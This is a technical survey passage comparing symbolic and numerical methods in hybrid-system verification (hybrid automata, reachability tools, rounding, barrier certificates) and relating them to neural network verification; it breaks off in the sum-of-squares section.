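# Symbolic and numerical methods in hybrid-system verification, and what their history suggests for neural network verification

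## The two verification problems and what soundness means in each

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. Two branches of formal verification deal with systems whose state consists of real numbers. Hybrid-system verification concerns physical processes under digital control, such as a car with cruise control, and researchers have developed techniques for it since the 1990s. Neural network verification concerns trained networks, and most of its tools date from the past decade. In both branches, some tools reason by exact logic, which makes them easier to trust, and others compute with rounded numbers, which usually makes them faster.

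### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid system has a state that follows differential equations and also makes discrete jumps between modes. Its usual formal model is the hybrid automaton, which *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) introduces with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat has two modes and one variable, the temperature x. In mode Off, x falls according to x′ = −0.1x, where x′ is its rate of change. In mode On, x rises according to x′ = 5 − 0.1x. The automaton starts in Off at 20 degrees.

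A jump condition determines when the automaton may switch modes, and an invariant condition limits how long it can stay in one. The heater may come on as soon as the temperature is below 19 degrees, and it must come on at 18 because the Off mode requires a temperature of at least 18. Similarly, the heater may go off above 21 degrees and must go off at 22.

In Off, the temperature after t time units is 20e^(−0.1t). It reaches 19 degrees, when the heater may come on, at about t = 0.51, and 18 degrees, when the heater must come on, at about t = 1.05. The heater can come on at any moment in between, so a single starting state leads to infinitely many runs. Engineers want this looseness because it lets a simple model cover a real device whose exact timing they do not know, but it also makes the model much harder to analyse.

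A hybrid automaton has finitely many real variables and a finite graph of modes and switches. Each mode has an initial condition, an invariant and a flow condition, which is either a differential equation or a looser constraint on the variables' rates of change. Each switch has a jump condition, which can also reset variables to new values. A run alternates between flowing within a mode and jumping to another.

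The reachability question is whether any run can enter a given set of unsafe states. If none can, the system is safe. The thermostat is safe when the unsafe set is "above 23 degrees", since neither mode can hold a temperature above 22. In a railway crossing example from Henzinger's paper, a train signals its approach 1,000 metres from a gate and travels at 30 to 50 metres per second. The controller reacts within u seconds, and the gate then needs 10 seconds to close. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. The fastest train covers the first 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, so any u below 9.8 seconds is short enough.

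That argument works because one case, the fastest train with the slowest controller, is worse than all the others. Most systems have no such obvious worst case. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, describes the general approach as a kind of exhaustive simulation. At each time step, a reachability tool computes all the states the system could have reached by then, whereas an ordinary simulation follows a single trajectory.

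### A network and its input box

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b). The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero.

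One of Bollig's examples is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is always x₂, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Trained networks have the same form, but nobody can read their weights in this way.

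Neural network verification means checking whether every input that meets a precondition gives an output that meets a postcondition (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). The precondition is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. A verifier either finds a counterexample in the box or concludes that there is none.

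The oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked a prototype made of 45 networks. Each network had 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that scored possible advisories. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

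Both fields therefore look for a bad case among infinitely many, and a system is safe if there is none. But a network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops, whereas a run of a hybrid automaton can keep jumping forever.

### Exact, rounded and enclosed answers

Suppose someone asks whether the thermostat's heater can still be off after one time unit. It can if 20e^(−0.1) is at least 18.

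A symbolic method uses exact arithmetic or logical derivation, so each step is a proof step. Here it could use the fact that e^(−y) is greater than 1 − y for every y other than zero. It follows that e^(−0.1) exceeds 0.9, so the temperature exceeds 18. A numerical method computes with finite-precision numbers. It evaluates the expression and gets about 18.0967, which is correct, but the result doesn't include a bound on its error.

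Numerical methods with rigorous error bounds lie between these. The basic one is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds them outward so that the true value stays inside. It derives a temperature between 18.096 and 18.098 from the bounds 0.9048 and 0.9049 on e^(−0.1). This is also a proof, provided the program computed the bounds correctly.

Whole tools show the same division. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Althoff and colleagues) contrasts reachability tools with theorem provers. Reachability tools cover the possible states with numerically computed sets, which are called a flowpipe when they cover a stretch of time. Theorem provers derive safety from axioms and can handle unknown parameters and unlimited time. The division is not clean, because the most trustworthy provers let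 an untrusted numerical procedure search for the key step of a proof and then certify that step from the axioms.

### What an over-approximation can prove

Computing the exact set of reachable states or outputs often takes too much computation or is impossible. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every state or output that can occur, and possibly more.

Suppose both inputs to the network that computes the larger of two numbers range from 0 to 1, and we want to check that the output never exceeds 1.5. It doesn't, since the true outputs range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. The first and second hidden neurons each lie between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0. Adding these bounds gives an output between 0 and 2.

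This enclosure would prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, but it can't show whether the output ever exceeds 1.5. It includes values between 1.5 and 2 only because the calculation let the first neuron reach 1, which requires x₂ = 0, at the same time as the second, which requires x₂ = 1. An over-approximation contains every real output, so it proves safety if it doesn't overlap the unsafe set. If it does overlap, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that never occur. Proving that the system is unsafe requires an actual input, or an actual run, that leads to the unsafe set.

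A verifier can remedy this by splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 and bounding each half separately. The upper bound drops to 1.5 in both halves, so the property holds. Splitting the range into k equal slices gives a bound of 1 + 1/k, which approaches the true maximum of 1 but never reaches it, so this kind of splitting cannot prove that the output is at most 1. Splitting on the state of the first ReLU can prove it, because the output equals x₁ where x₁ is at least x₂ and equals x₂ elsewhere, and neither input exceeds 1.

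A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Katz and colleagues use a stricter sense of soundness in which a reported counterexample must also be real.

Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the example shows. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the main choice in network verification as one between complete tools, which use branch and bound and can take exponential time, and incomplete tools, which compute a single relaxation in polynomial time. Branch and bound splits the problem until a quickly computed bound decides each part. Hybrid-system tools can also use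 delta-completeness, which allows a solver to answer that the constraints are satisfiable once loosened by a stated amount.

### The limits on hybrid automata

A question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Questions about hybrid automata can become undecidable when the automata are only slightly more complex than the simplest cases. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change can vary within a fixed interval. In their example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second with it in the other.

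Reachability is decidable for these automata under two restrictions. The automaton must never compare variables whose rates are bounded by different intervals, and it must reset a variable whenever that variable's interval changes. The algorithm replaces each variable with two that track its smallest and largest possible values. This reduces the problem to automata whose only variables are clocks, a case Alur and Dill had already solved.

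Without either restriction, the question becomes undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to an automaton with ordinary clocks is enough to make it so. The proof encodes a two-counter machine, a program that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers but can still simulate any computer. The automaton's continuous variables store the counters, and it reaches its unsafe mode exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

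The thermostat lies outside the decidable class because its rate of change depends on the temperature. Replacing the rates with intervals doesn't bring it into the class, because the interval changes at each switch while the temperature isn't reset. Between 18 and 22 degrees, the temperature falls at 1.8 to 2.2 degrees per time unit in Off and rises at 2.8 to 3.2 in On. The thermostat is still plainly safe. Undecidability applies to a class of systems and doesn't determine how hard it is to verify a particular member.

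*Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) reports that undecidability mostly survives in models where every run carries some error, with a few decidable exceptions. This matters because the encoding used to prove undecidability needs variables to hold exact values, and real devices drift. Limiting total time does not make the general rectangular case decidable either, because a run can make any number of jumps in a finite time.

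No tool for general hybrid automata can be sound, complete and certain to halt, so tools give up one of these. When a tool can compute each step exactly, as it can if every variable's rate is independent of the current state, repeating steps from the initial set will eventually find any reachable unsafe state. On a safe system, the same procedure may run forever. Other tools limit the number of jumps, or over-approximate and sometimes answer "unknown". Henzinger remarked that in practice "strong termination guarantees are always elusive" and that the procedures are often worth trying anyway. Abate and colleagues see the lack of sharp theoretical bounds as a reason to give experiments more weight.

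### The limits on ReLU networks

A verification algorithm always exists for ReLU networks. Bollig proves this by rewriting the network as a formula. Each neuron with weighted sum z and output y becomes the statement "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z", and conjunction joins the layers. The formula belongs to linear real arithmetic, the logic of sums and inequalities over the real numbers, which is decidable.

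Katz and colleagues stated that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. They translated 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, into a network. A clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 0 or 1, becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1.

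*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the published proof. One gap was that the component meant to force the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 also let through values in the middle. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with |x − ½| − ½, built from two ReLUs, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also changed the evidence for a violation from an input, which might need too many digits to write down, to a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check for a violation in polynomial time. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but it is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer.

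The hardness concerns the search for a bad input. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding the opposite claim, that every input in the box is safe, is co-NP-complete. When a bad input exists, there is always short evidence of it, but there is no such guarantee for safety unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

NP-completeness rules out a fast method for all networks (unless P equals NP), but it implies little about the ones engineers train, so how hard those are to verify has to be found by experiment. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, and no program could try them all. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds fixed the rest. It proved the property about an aircraft directly ahead and approaching on all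 42 networks that property applied to, in under eight hours in total. On another property it proved 41 cases and ran out of time on four. However, Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, the worst case remains hard on average after random noise is added to the weights.

The results also depend on the activation function and on running the network only once. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that ReLU networks with one neuron per layer can be verified in polynomial time. For some curved activations, verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network with four neurons per layer can simulate any computer if its output is repeatedly fed back as its input. Reachability is then undecidable, as it is for hybrid automata,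 unless the number of repetitions is limited. A fixed limit allows the loop to be unrolled into a single deeper network, which puts the problem back in NP. Much of the extra difficulty in hybrid-system theory thus comes from the loop, and a network that steers a vehicle also runs in a loop.

### Rounding and the order of addition

All these results assume exact real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218.

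The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using single-precision arithmetic can return 0. Working from left to right, it first adds 2²⁴ and 1. The result, 16,777,217, is exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1. A neuron that adds these three terms outputs 0 or 1 depending on the order, which is one way a deployed network can differ from its mathematical model.

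Verifiers also round, so a program that implements a sound method can still produce an invalid proof. For example, if the exact upper bound on an output is 1.50000001 but the program computes 1.49999999, it will report that the output stays below 1.5 without having proved it.

Katz and colleagues estimated that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and Reluplex can need millions of steps on one network. They tried four SMT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied) on eight simple queries. Two solvers answered two queries each and the other two answered none, which the team attributed partly to exact arithmetic. Reluplex answered all eight in double precision. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. The team wrote that this raises confidence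 in the answers but "does not guarantee soundness".

Interval arithmetic would restore the guarantee for a sum like the one above. It rounds outward, so it places 2²⁴ + 1 between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and subtracting 2²⁴ then gives the interval from 0 to 2. In the other order it returns exactly 1. Both answers contain the true sum, so the order of addition affects only how tight the bound is.

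## Flowpipe tools: from exact polyhedra to floating-point sets

A flowpipe tool takes a set of states, computes a set that contains everything the system can reach in the next short time step, and repeats the process from the result. How it stores these sets largely determines which equations it can handle, how fast the over-approximation grows and whether rounding can make an answer wrong. The first tools stored polyhedra exactly and could analyze systems with only a handful of variables. The largest analyses now run in floating point and involve more than 100,000 variables, but only for linear systems that never switch modes.

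### Exact polyhedra in HyTech and PHAVer

HyTech (1995) was the first tool to compute reachable sets for the class called linear hybrid automata. Each mode of such an automaton sets linear limits on the variables' rates of change, and these limits cannot depend on the variables' current values. The definition includes a clock that drifts by up to 10 percent but not the equation x′ = x. For each mode, HyTech stored the reachable states as a union of polyhedra (regions with flat faces), each described by linear inequalities.

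The tool can compute a time step in such an automaton exactly because it only has to consider straight paths. If a curved path that satisfies the limits connects two states, the straight line between them satisfies the limits too. The tool therefore extends the polyhedron along straight lines in every permitted direction, and the result is another polyhedron.

*HyTech*, by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, works through a thermostat that starts at 2 degrees with the heater on, switches off at 3 degrees and switches on again at 1. While the heater is on, the temperature follows x′ = 5 − x. HyTech needs constant bounds on the rate, so the user has to replace it with an interval, here 2 to 4 degrees per minute. After t minutes of heating, the temperature lies between 2 + 2t and 2 + 4t, and it reaches 3 degrees after a quarter to half a minute. HyTech alternated calculations like this with mode switches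 until it found no new states, after 73 rounds. This proved that the heater runs for less than two thirds of the first hour.

The same model gives an upper limit of 36 minutes on the heater's running time in that hour. Splitting the heating mode at 2 degrees narrows the rates and lowers the limit to 33⅓ minutes. Another translation replaces the temperature with a clock that restarts at each switch, encloses the resulting logarithms between multiples of 0.01, and gives 23.51 minutes. Solving the original equations by hand gives about 23.28 minutes. HyTech computed the first three limits without rounding, and all three are correct, so the gap between 36 and 23.28 comes entirely from the intervals that the user substituted, which exact arithmetic cannot tighten.

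Exact polyhedra do have an advantage when a design has an unknown constant. In a version of the railway crossing where the controller's clock drifts, HyTech treated the distance of the sensor that detects the train as a variable that never changes. It found that the gate closes in time exactly when this distance exceeds 287 7/9 metres, whereas a simulation could have tested only one distance at a time. The worst case is again the fastest train with the slowest controller. The slowest clock takes 5/0.9 time units to count to 5. A train moving at 50 metres per time unit covers 277 7/9 metres in that time, and the safety distance adds another 10 metres.

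The computation polyhedra require rises steeply with the number of variables. Some operations are fast when a program lists a polyhedron's faces and others when it lists the corners, so HyTech kept both lists. A cube in 10 dimensions has 20 faces and 1,024 corners, and in 50 dimensions it has 100 faces and about 10¹⁵ corners. Doyen and colleagues note that HyTech was also limited by its use of standard integers, which quickly overflowed. For instance, if a mode switch sets x to 0.9x, the denominator of x grows tenfold each time, and after ten switches it no longer fits in 32 bits.

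Published case studies with HyTech include a Philips audio control protocol, a steam boiler and an aircraft landing gear. Henzinger and colleagues themselves recommended numerical tools for systems whose main difficulty is the continuous motion, because the substituted intervals would probably be too crude.

PHAVer, its successor, removed the overflow problem. Verimag's *PHAVer* page lists "exact and robust arithmetic with unlimited precision" as the tool's first feature. But unlimited integers can grow very long. After 100 switches, the denominator in the example above has 101 digits. PHAVer can therefore replace an inequality with a slightly weaker one that has shorter coefficients. For example, it can replace 1,000,003x ≤ 2,000,001 with x ≤ 2, which the original inequality implies. This rounding enlarges the polyhedron slightly but never removes a reachable state.

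PHAVer also automated a step that HyTech's users did by hand. When the equations are affine, meaning that rates depend linearly on the current state, PHAVer splits the state space into regions and encloses the rates in each one. Doyen and colleagues report results for academic benchmarks with simple dynamics and up to 14 variables, and for an oscillator circuit with three variables. Exact polyhedra have remained in use for systems this small, and a competition report by Bu (2022) includes both PHAVer and its successor, PHAVerLite.

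### Boxes and the wrapping effect

Some of HyTech's developers had meanwhile tried a numerical method. In *Beyond HyTech*, Henzinger, Horowitz and colleagues (2000) describe HyperTech, a tool that accepts linear and nonlinear differential equations directly and encloses their solutions in boxes, with one interval per variable. They tested it on a thermostat with a delay, a two-tank water system and an aircraft collision-avoidance protocol, and found it more accurate than polyhedral approximation.

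An interval solver typically takes a time step in two stages. Suppose the heater in the thermostat above is off, so that x′ = −x, and the temperature is exactly 3 degrees. The solver first picks a trial range for the temperature over the next 0.1 minutes, say 2.6 to 3.1 degrees. If the temperature stays in that range, it falls by between 2.6 and 3.1 degrees per minute, and so it stays between 2.69 and 3. Because this interval lies inside the trial range, a standard theorem on differential equations guarantees that the temperature does stay in the trial range throughout the step.

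In the second stage, the solver uses this range to bound the error of a more accurate formula. The first two terms of the Taylor series give 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, and the remainder is 0.005 times some value between 2.69 and 3. The temperature after 0.1 minutes therefore lies between 2.713 and 2.715 (the true value is about 2.7145). The solver rounds every operation outward, so the enclosure also covers rounding errors.

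Boxes work well for one variable but can become much too large for two. Suppose a system rotates the plane, with x′ = −y and y′ = x, and starts in the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1. After an eighth of a turn, the true set is the same square with its corners on the axes, at a distance of √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around it runs from −√2 to √2 in both directions. The tool stores only this box, so the next eighth of a turn starts from it and widens it by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the system has made a full turn and every state is back where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as it should be.

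Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. It occurs even in exact arithmetic, and shorter steps make it worse. Turning a box through a small angle θ and enclosing it in a new box widens it by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. With 16 steps per turn, the box widens by a factor of about 72 over a full turn. As the steps get shorter, that factor approaches e^(2π), about 535.

The same loss occurs when a verifier bounds a neural network layer by layer with intervals. Suppose each of eight layers rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees, using weights of about ±0.707, and adds biases large enough to keep every value positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing. The eight rotations make a full turn, so the network returns its input plus a constant. But the interval bounds widen by a factor of √2 at every layer and end up 16 times too wide.

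Interval bounds can loosen more in wider layers. A layer of 100 neurons whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1 can preserve distances exactly, but it widens a box of equal intervals tenfold. If the next layer reverses it, the output equals the input, but the bounds are 100 times too wide. Separate intervals cannot represent the fact that two neurons depend on the same input, which is also why the three-neuron network that computes the larger of two numbers had an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. This error can grow with each layer, as it can with each time step in a flowpipe.

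### Zonotopes and support functions

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors, called generators. It contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. The box above has its centre at the origin and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate it by 45 degrees, a program rotates the generators to (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), and it doesn't need a new box. After eight steps the generators are back at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the set has not grown.

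Uncertain inputs are almost as easy to include. Suppose a disturbance can push each variable by up to 0.1 after every step. The program then adds (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) to the list of generators at each step. After a full turn the list has 18 generators, and the upper bound on x is about 1.97, which is the exact maximum, whereas boxes would give 19.6.

The list of generators keeps growing, however, and reaches 2,002 after 1,000 steps. Tools then replace many short generators with a few that cover them, which brings back some over-approximation. Zonotopes also work for neural networks, since they pass through the linear part of a layer without loss, and new error arises only at ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative.

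SpaceEx, which also incorporates PHAVer, avoids the list by using support functions. The support function of a set gives, for any direction d, the largest value of d·x over the points x in the set. This value is 1 for the original box in the direction (1, 0). To find the value after the system has applied a matrix A, a program evaluates the original support function in the direction Aᵀd, without computing the transformed set. Eight rotations bring the direction (1, 0) back to itself, so the value is again 1. The program finds the value for the sum of two sets by adding their values.

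Each direction gives one face of an enclosing polyhedron, and the user can choose how many directions to compute. A box in 100 dimensions needs only 200. A close fit can require many more, because the number of directions needed for an error of ε in n dimensions grows like 1/εⁿ⁻¹, though Doyen and colleagues remark that a few are enough in some examples. In 2011, SpaceEx's developers reported analyzing hybrid systems with more than 100 variables, compared with 14 for PHAVer.

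A flowpipe must also cover the time between two steps. Doyen and colleagues describe one construction that takes the smallest convex set around the start and end sets and enlarges it to allow for the curvature of the trajectories. For the rotating box and a step of 0.1, their formula enlarges the set by e^0.1 − 1.1, or about 0.0052, in every direction. With a step of 0.01, it enlarges the set by about 0.00005.

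Mode switches are harder, because the overlap between a zonotope and a switching condition is usually not a zonotope. With support functions, computing the overlap requires solving an optimisation problem, and SpaceEx converts to polyhedra at this point. A switch can also multiply the number of flowpipes, because each set that overlaps the condition can start a new one. If ten successive sets overlap the condition at each of five switches, this could lead to 100,000 flowpipes. Tools merge these sets to avoid this, which adds over-approximation.

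CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes for linear equations. It can handle a nonlinear equation by replacing it with a linear one near the current set, bounding the error and treating that error as an uncertain input. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give its results on a model of heat spreading through a block, with one temperature variable for each point on a grid. With 125,000 variables, CORA needed 1,193 seconds to verify the highest temperature at the centre. With a million variables, neither CORA nor the other competing tool, JuliaReach, produced a result. Storing the full matrix for that case would take eight terabytes.

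The heat model with 125,000 variables has no mode switches or uncertain inputs, and the property concerns the temperature at a single point, so a tool can work with very few directions. For this instance, CORA used support functions instead of zonotopes and replaced the huge matrix with a small one that approximates its effect. By contrast, a vehicle powertrain among the same report's hybrid benchmarks has at most 51 continuous variables.

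### Taylor models in Flow*

A nonlinear equation bends a zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope. Flow* stores Taylor models, each made of a polynomial and an interval that contains the remaining error. The polynomial can describe curved sets and tracks how each state depends on the starting state.

Suppose x′ = −x² and x starts at an unknown value a between 0.9 and 1.1. Over a step of 0.1, the polynomial a − a²t approximates the solution at time t. To bound its error, a program can guess that the error lies between −0.02 and 0.02. It then substitutes the polynomial plus this interval for x in the integral form of the equation, x(t) = a − ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds. The result is the same polynomial with an error between −0.005 and 0.018. Since this interval lies inside the guessed one, the guess is correct, and the narrower interval is also a valid bound on the error.

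At t = 0.1 the polynomial is a − 0.1a², which ranges from 0.819 to 0.979. With the error added, x lies between 0.814 and 0.997, while the true range is 0.826 to 0.991. Plain interval arithmetic bounds a and 0.1a² separately and gives 0.774 to 1.037. The next step starts from the polynomial in a, so terms that depend on a can still cancel.

The number of terms limits the method. A polynomial of degree 4 can have 1,001 terms in 10 variables and 316,251 in 50. Switching conditions are again a problem, because the overlap generally has no exact description as a Taylor model. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2020) uses polynomial zonotopes, which generalise Taylor models and in which products of the multipliers can also scale the generators. CORA's developers adopted these for nonlinear systems.

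### What samples cannot decide

All of these methods use the equations themselves as well as numbers computed from them. *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (Platzer and Clarke, 2007) showed why they must. Each time step in a flowpipe computes the image of a set, which is the set of points to which a function sends its members. Platzer and Clarke proved that even a single continuous step is not semidecidable for a program that can only evaluate the function numerically at individual points. This means that no such program can confirm every true case in finite time without also confirming some false ones.

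Suppose a program computes the height of a single trajectory at times 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, gets 0 each time, and must decide whether the height ever reaches 1. A smooth curve can pass through all 11 points and still rise to 1 and fall back between two of them. More samples narrow the gaps, but a narrower spike still fits. Platzer (2012), in *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination*, adds that such programs cannot reliably refute false cases either, and that tolerating arbitrarily large errors in the decision does not help.

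A bound on the slope solves the problem. If the height changes by at most 5 per unit of time, it can rise by at most 0.25 between samples 0.1 apart, since it has to go up and come back down in that time. The curve therefore stays below 1. If the bound is 50, the height could rise by 2.5, so the program would need samples less than 0.04 apart. Platzer and Clarke showed that bounds on derivatives are enough in general. They also proved that purely numerical programs can compute the image correctly with arbitrarily high probability, which is weaker than a proof but may be enough for some purposes.

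Flowpipe tools obtain such bounds from the equations. In the interval step for the thermostat, the solver substituted the range 2.6 to 3.1 for x in x′ = −x, which gave a slope between −3.1 and −2.6. The enclosure depends on this small piece of symbolic reasoning inside a numerical method.

Ordinary simulators have no equivalent procedure. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods* (Bouissou, Mimram and Chapoutot, 2013) describes one of the solvers in Simulink, a widely used simulation program. The solver computes each time step with two formulas of different accuracy and accepts the result if they roughly agree, which estimates the error but does not bound it. Simulink also checks the switching condition only at the two ends of a time step, so it misses a condition that becomes true and then false again in between.

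Bouissou and colleagues' own tool, HySon, turns the same formulas into guaranteed ones. It uses derivatives of the equation to bound the error of each step, and it stores sets as affine forms, which are zonotopes written as sums of shared unknowns. On their benchmarks, they found this generally more efficient than Taylor models. They also required the enclosure to cover floating-point errors.

### Which tools account for rounding

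The theorems behind zonotopes and support functions assume exact arithmetic. In the rotating box example, the rotation matrix has entries of ±0.70710678…. If a program stores them as ±0.707 and makes no other error, each step shrinks the zonotope by a factor of 0.99985, and after a full turn its generators have length 0.9988 instead of 1. The program would report that x is below 0.999 at that moment, although some states have returned to x = 1. In double precision the error is about twelve orders of magnitude smaller, but the computed set can still leave out reachable states.

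SpaceEx's support-function algorithms and CORA both compute in ordinary floating point. CORA runs in MATLAB, which by default rounds each result to the nearest double-precision number. The formula that enlarges the first set to account for curvature has no term for rounding error.

The over-approximation usually leaves a margin much larger than the rounding error. For the rotating box with a step of 0.1, the curvature formula adds 0.0052, while an arc of that length bulges by only about 0.00125. The difference is more than ten trillion times the rounding error of a single operation. This makes a wrong answer unlikely, but nobody has proved that the margin is always large enough.

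The margin also shrinks when users shorten the time step to be more precise, because the curvature term falls with the square of the step length while the number of operations rises. In one benchmark in the report by Althoff and colleagues, a beam model with 2,000 variables and a varying load, JuliaReach took ten million steps of 10⁻⁹ to cover a total time of 0.01. Adding ten million positive numbers one after another in double precision can cause a relative error of up to about one part in a billion.

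The papers on these tools discuss wrong "safe" verdicts caused by rounding as a possibility but document no examples. Such errors would be hard to notice because most benchmarks have no exact answer to compare with, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Althoff and colleagues describe a generator of random test systems that can also produce systems known to be unsafe. This provides some check, though it would catch a serious mistake in an algorithm more readily than an error in the sixteenth digit.

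Other tools do cover rounding, without exact arithmetic. HSolver divides the state space into boxes and discards those that the constraints rule out. It uses fast machine-precision numbers and rounds them in the safe direction, so round-off errors cannot affect the correctness of its results, according to Doyen and colleagues. Flow* stores the coefficients of its polynomials as intervals and rounds them outward. Ariadne builds its sets from numerical operations with rigorous error bounds. DynIbex uses guaranteed Runge–Kutta formulas and affine forms like HySon's, and Chapoutot worked on both tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) lists CORA, Ariadne and DynIbex as participants in that year's competition for nonlinear systems, so neither approach to rounding has displaced the other.

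Outward rounding does not protect against bugs in the program. Fabian Immler addressed these by writing a solver in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof. The solver combines zonotopes with a Runge–Kutta formula, and a machine-checked proof shows that the sets it computes contain the true solution despite rounding in each operation. Users must still trust Isabelle's small proof-checking core, the translation of the solver into executable code, the compiler, and the hardware. Immler used the solver to confirm the numerical part of Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, have a strange attractor. Kochdumper and colleagues list Isabelle/HOL alongside CORA and Flow* as a reachability tool for nonlinear systems.

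## Sum-of-squares barrier certificates and the repair of approximate proofs

A flowpipe proves safety only for the time it covers. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed a way to prove safety for unlimited time without computing reachable sets. The method searches for a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. Researchers usually find one by semidefinite programming, a form of numerical optimisation, so the function satisfies the required conditions only approximately. Since about 2007, several groups have worked on turning these approximate proofs into rigorous ones.

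### The conditions for a barrier certificate

A function B of the state is a barrier certificate if it is zero or negative at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never increases along a trajectory. Checking the last condition doesn't require solving the differential equation, because the rate of change of B follows from the derivative of B and the right-hand side of the equation.

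Suppose x′ = −x³, the system starts with |x| at most 1, and the unsafe states are those with |x| at least 2. The function B = x² − 2 is a barrier certificate. At the starting states it is at most 1 − 2 = −1, and at the unsafe states it is at least 4 − 2 = 2. Its rate of change is 2x · (−x³) = −2x⁴, which is never positive. So B stays at −1 or below, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A hybrid system needs one function per mode, and a jump must not lead to a state where the new mode's function is positive. For the thermostat that must stay at or below 23 degrees, B can be x − 22.5 in mode Off and the constant −1 in mode On. In Off, the temperature falls, so B falls too. B is −2.5 at the starting temperature of 20 degrees and positive above 23. In On, B is constant, and it doesn't have to be positive anywhere because On never allows more than 22 degrees. The thermostat therefore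 switches to Off at 22 degrees or less, where x − 22.5 is at most −0.5, and the proof holds for any number of switches.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a looser version, in which B must not increase at points where B is zero, with no restriction on its rate of change elsewhere. This version does not guarantee safety. If x′ = 1 and B = x³, the rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only point where B is zero. The looser conditions therefore hold for a system that starts at −1 and is unsafe at 1, yet the state reaches 1 in two time units. The stricter version is correct, and it suits numerical optimisation better because its certificates form a convex set (the average of two certificates is another certificate).

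### From inequalities to a matrix

Each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative, and deciding that is NP-hard in general. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore require the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials. This condition is stronger, but polynomials that satisfy it are easier to find. For instance, p = (x² − 1)² + x² can't be negative because both terms are squares.

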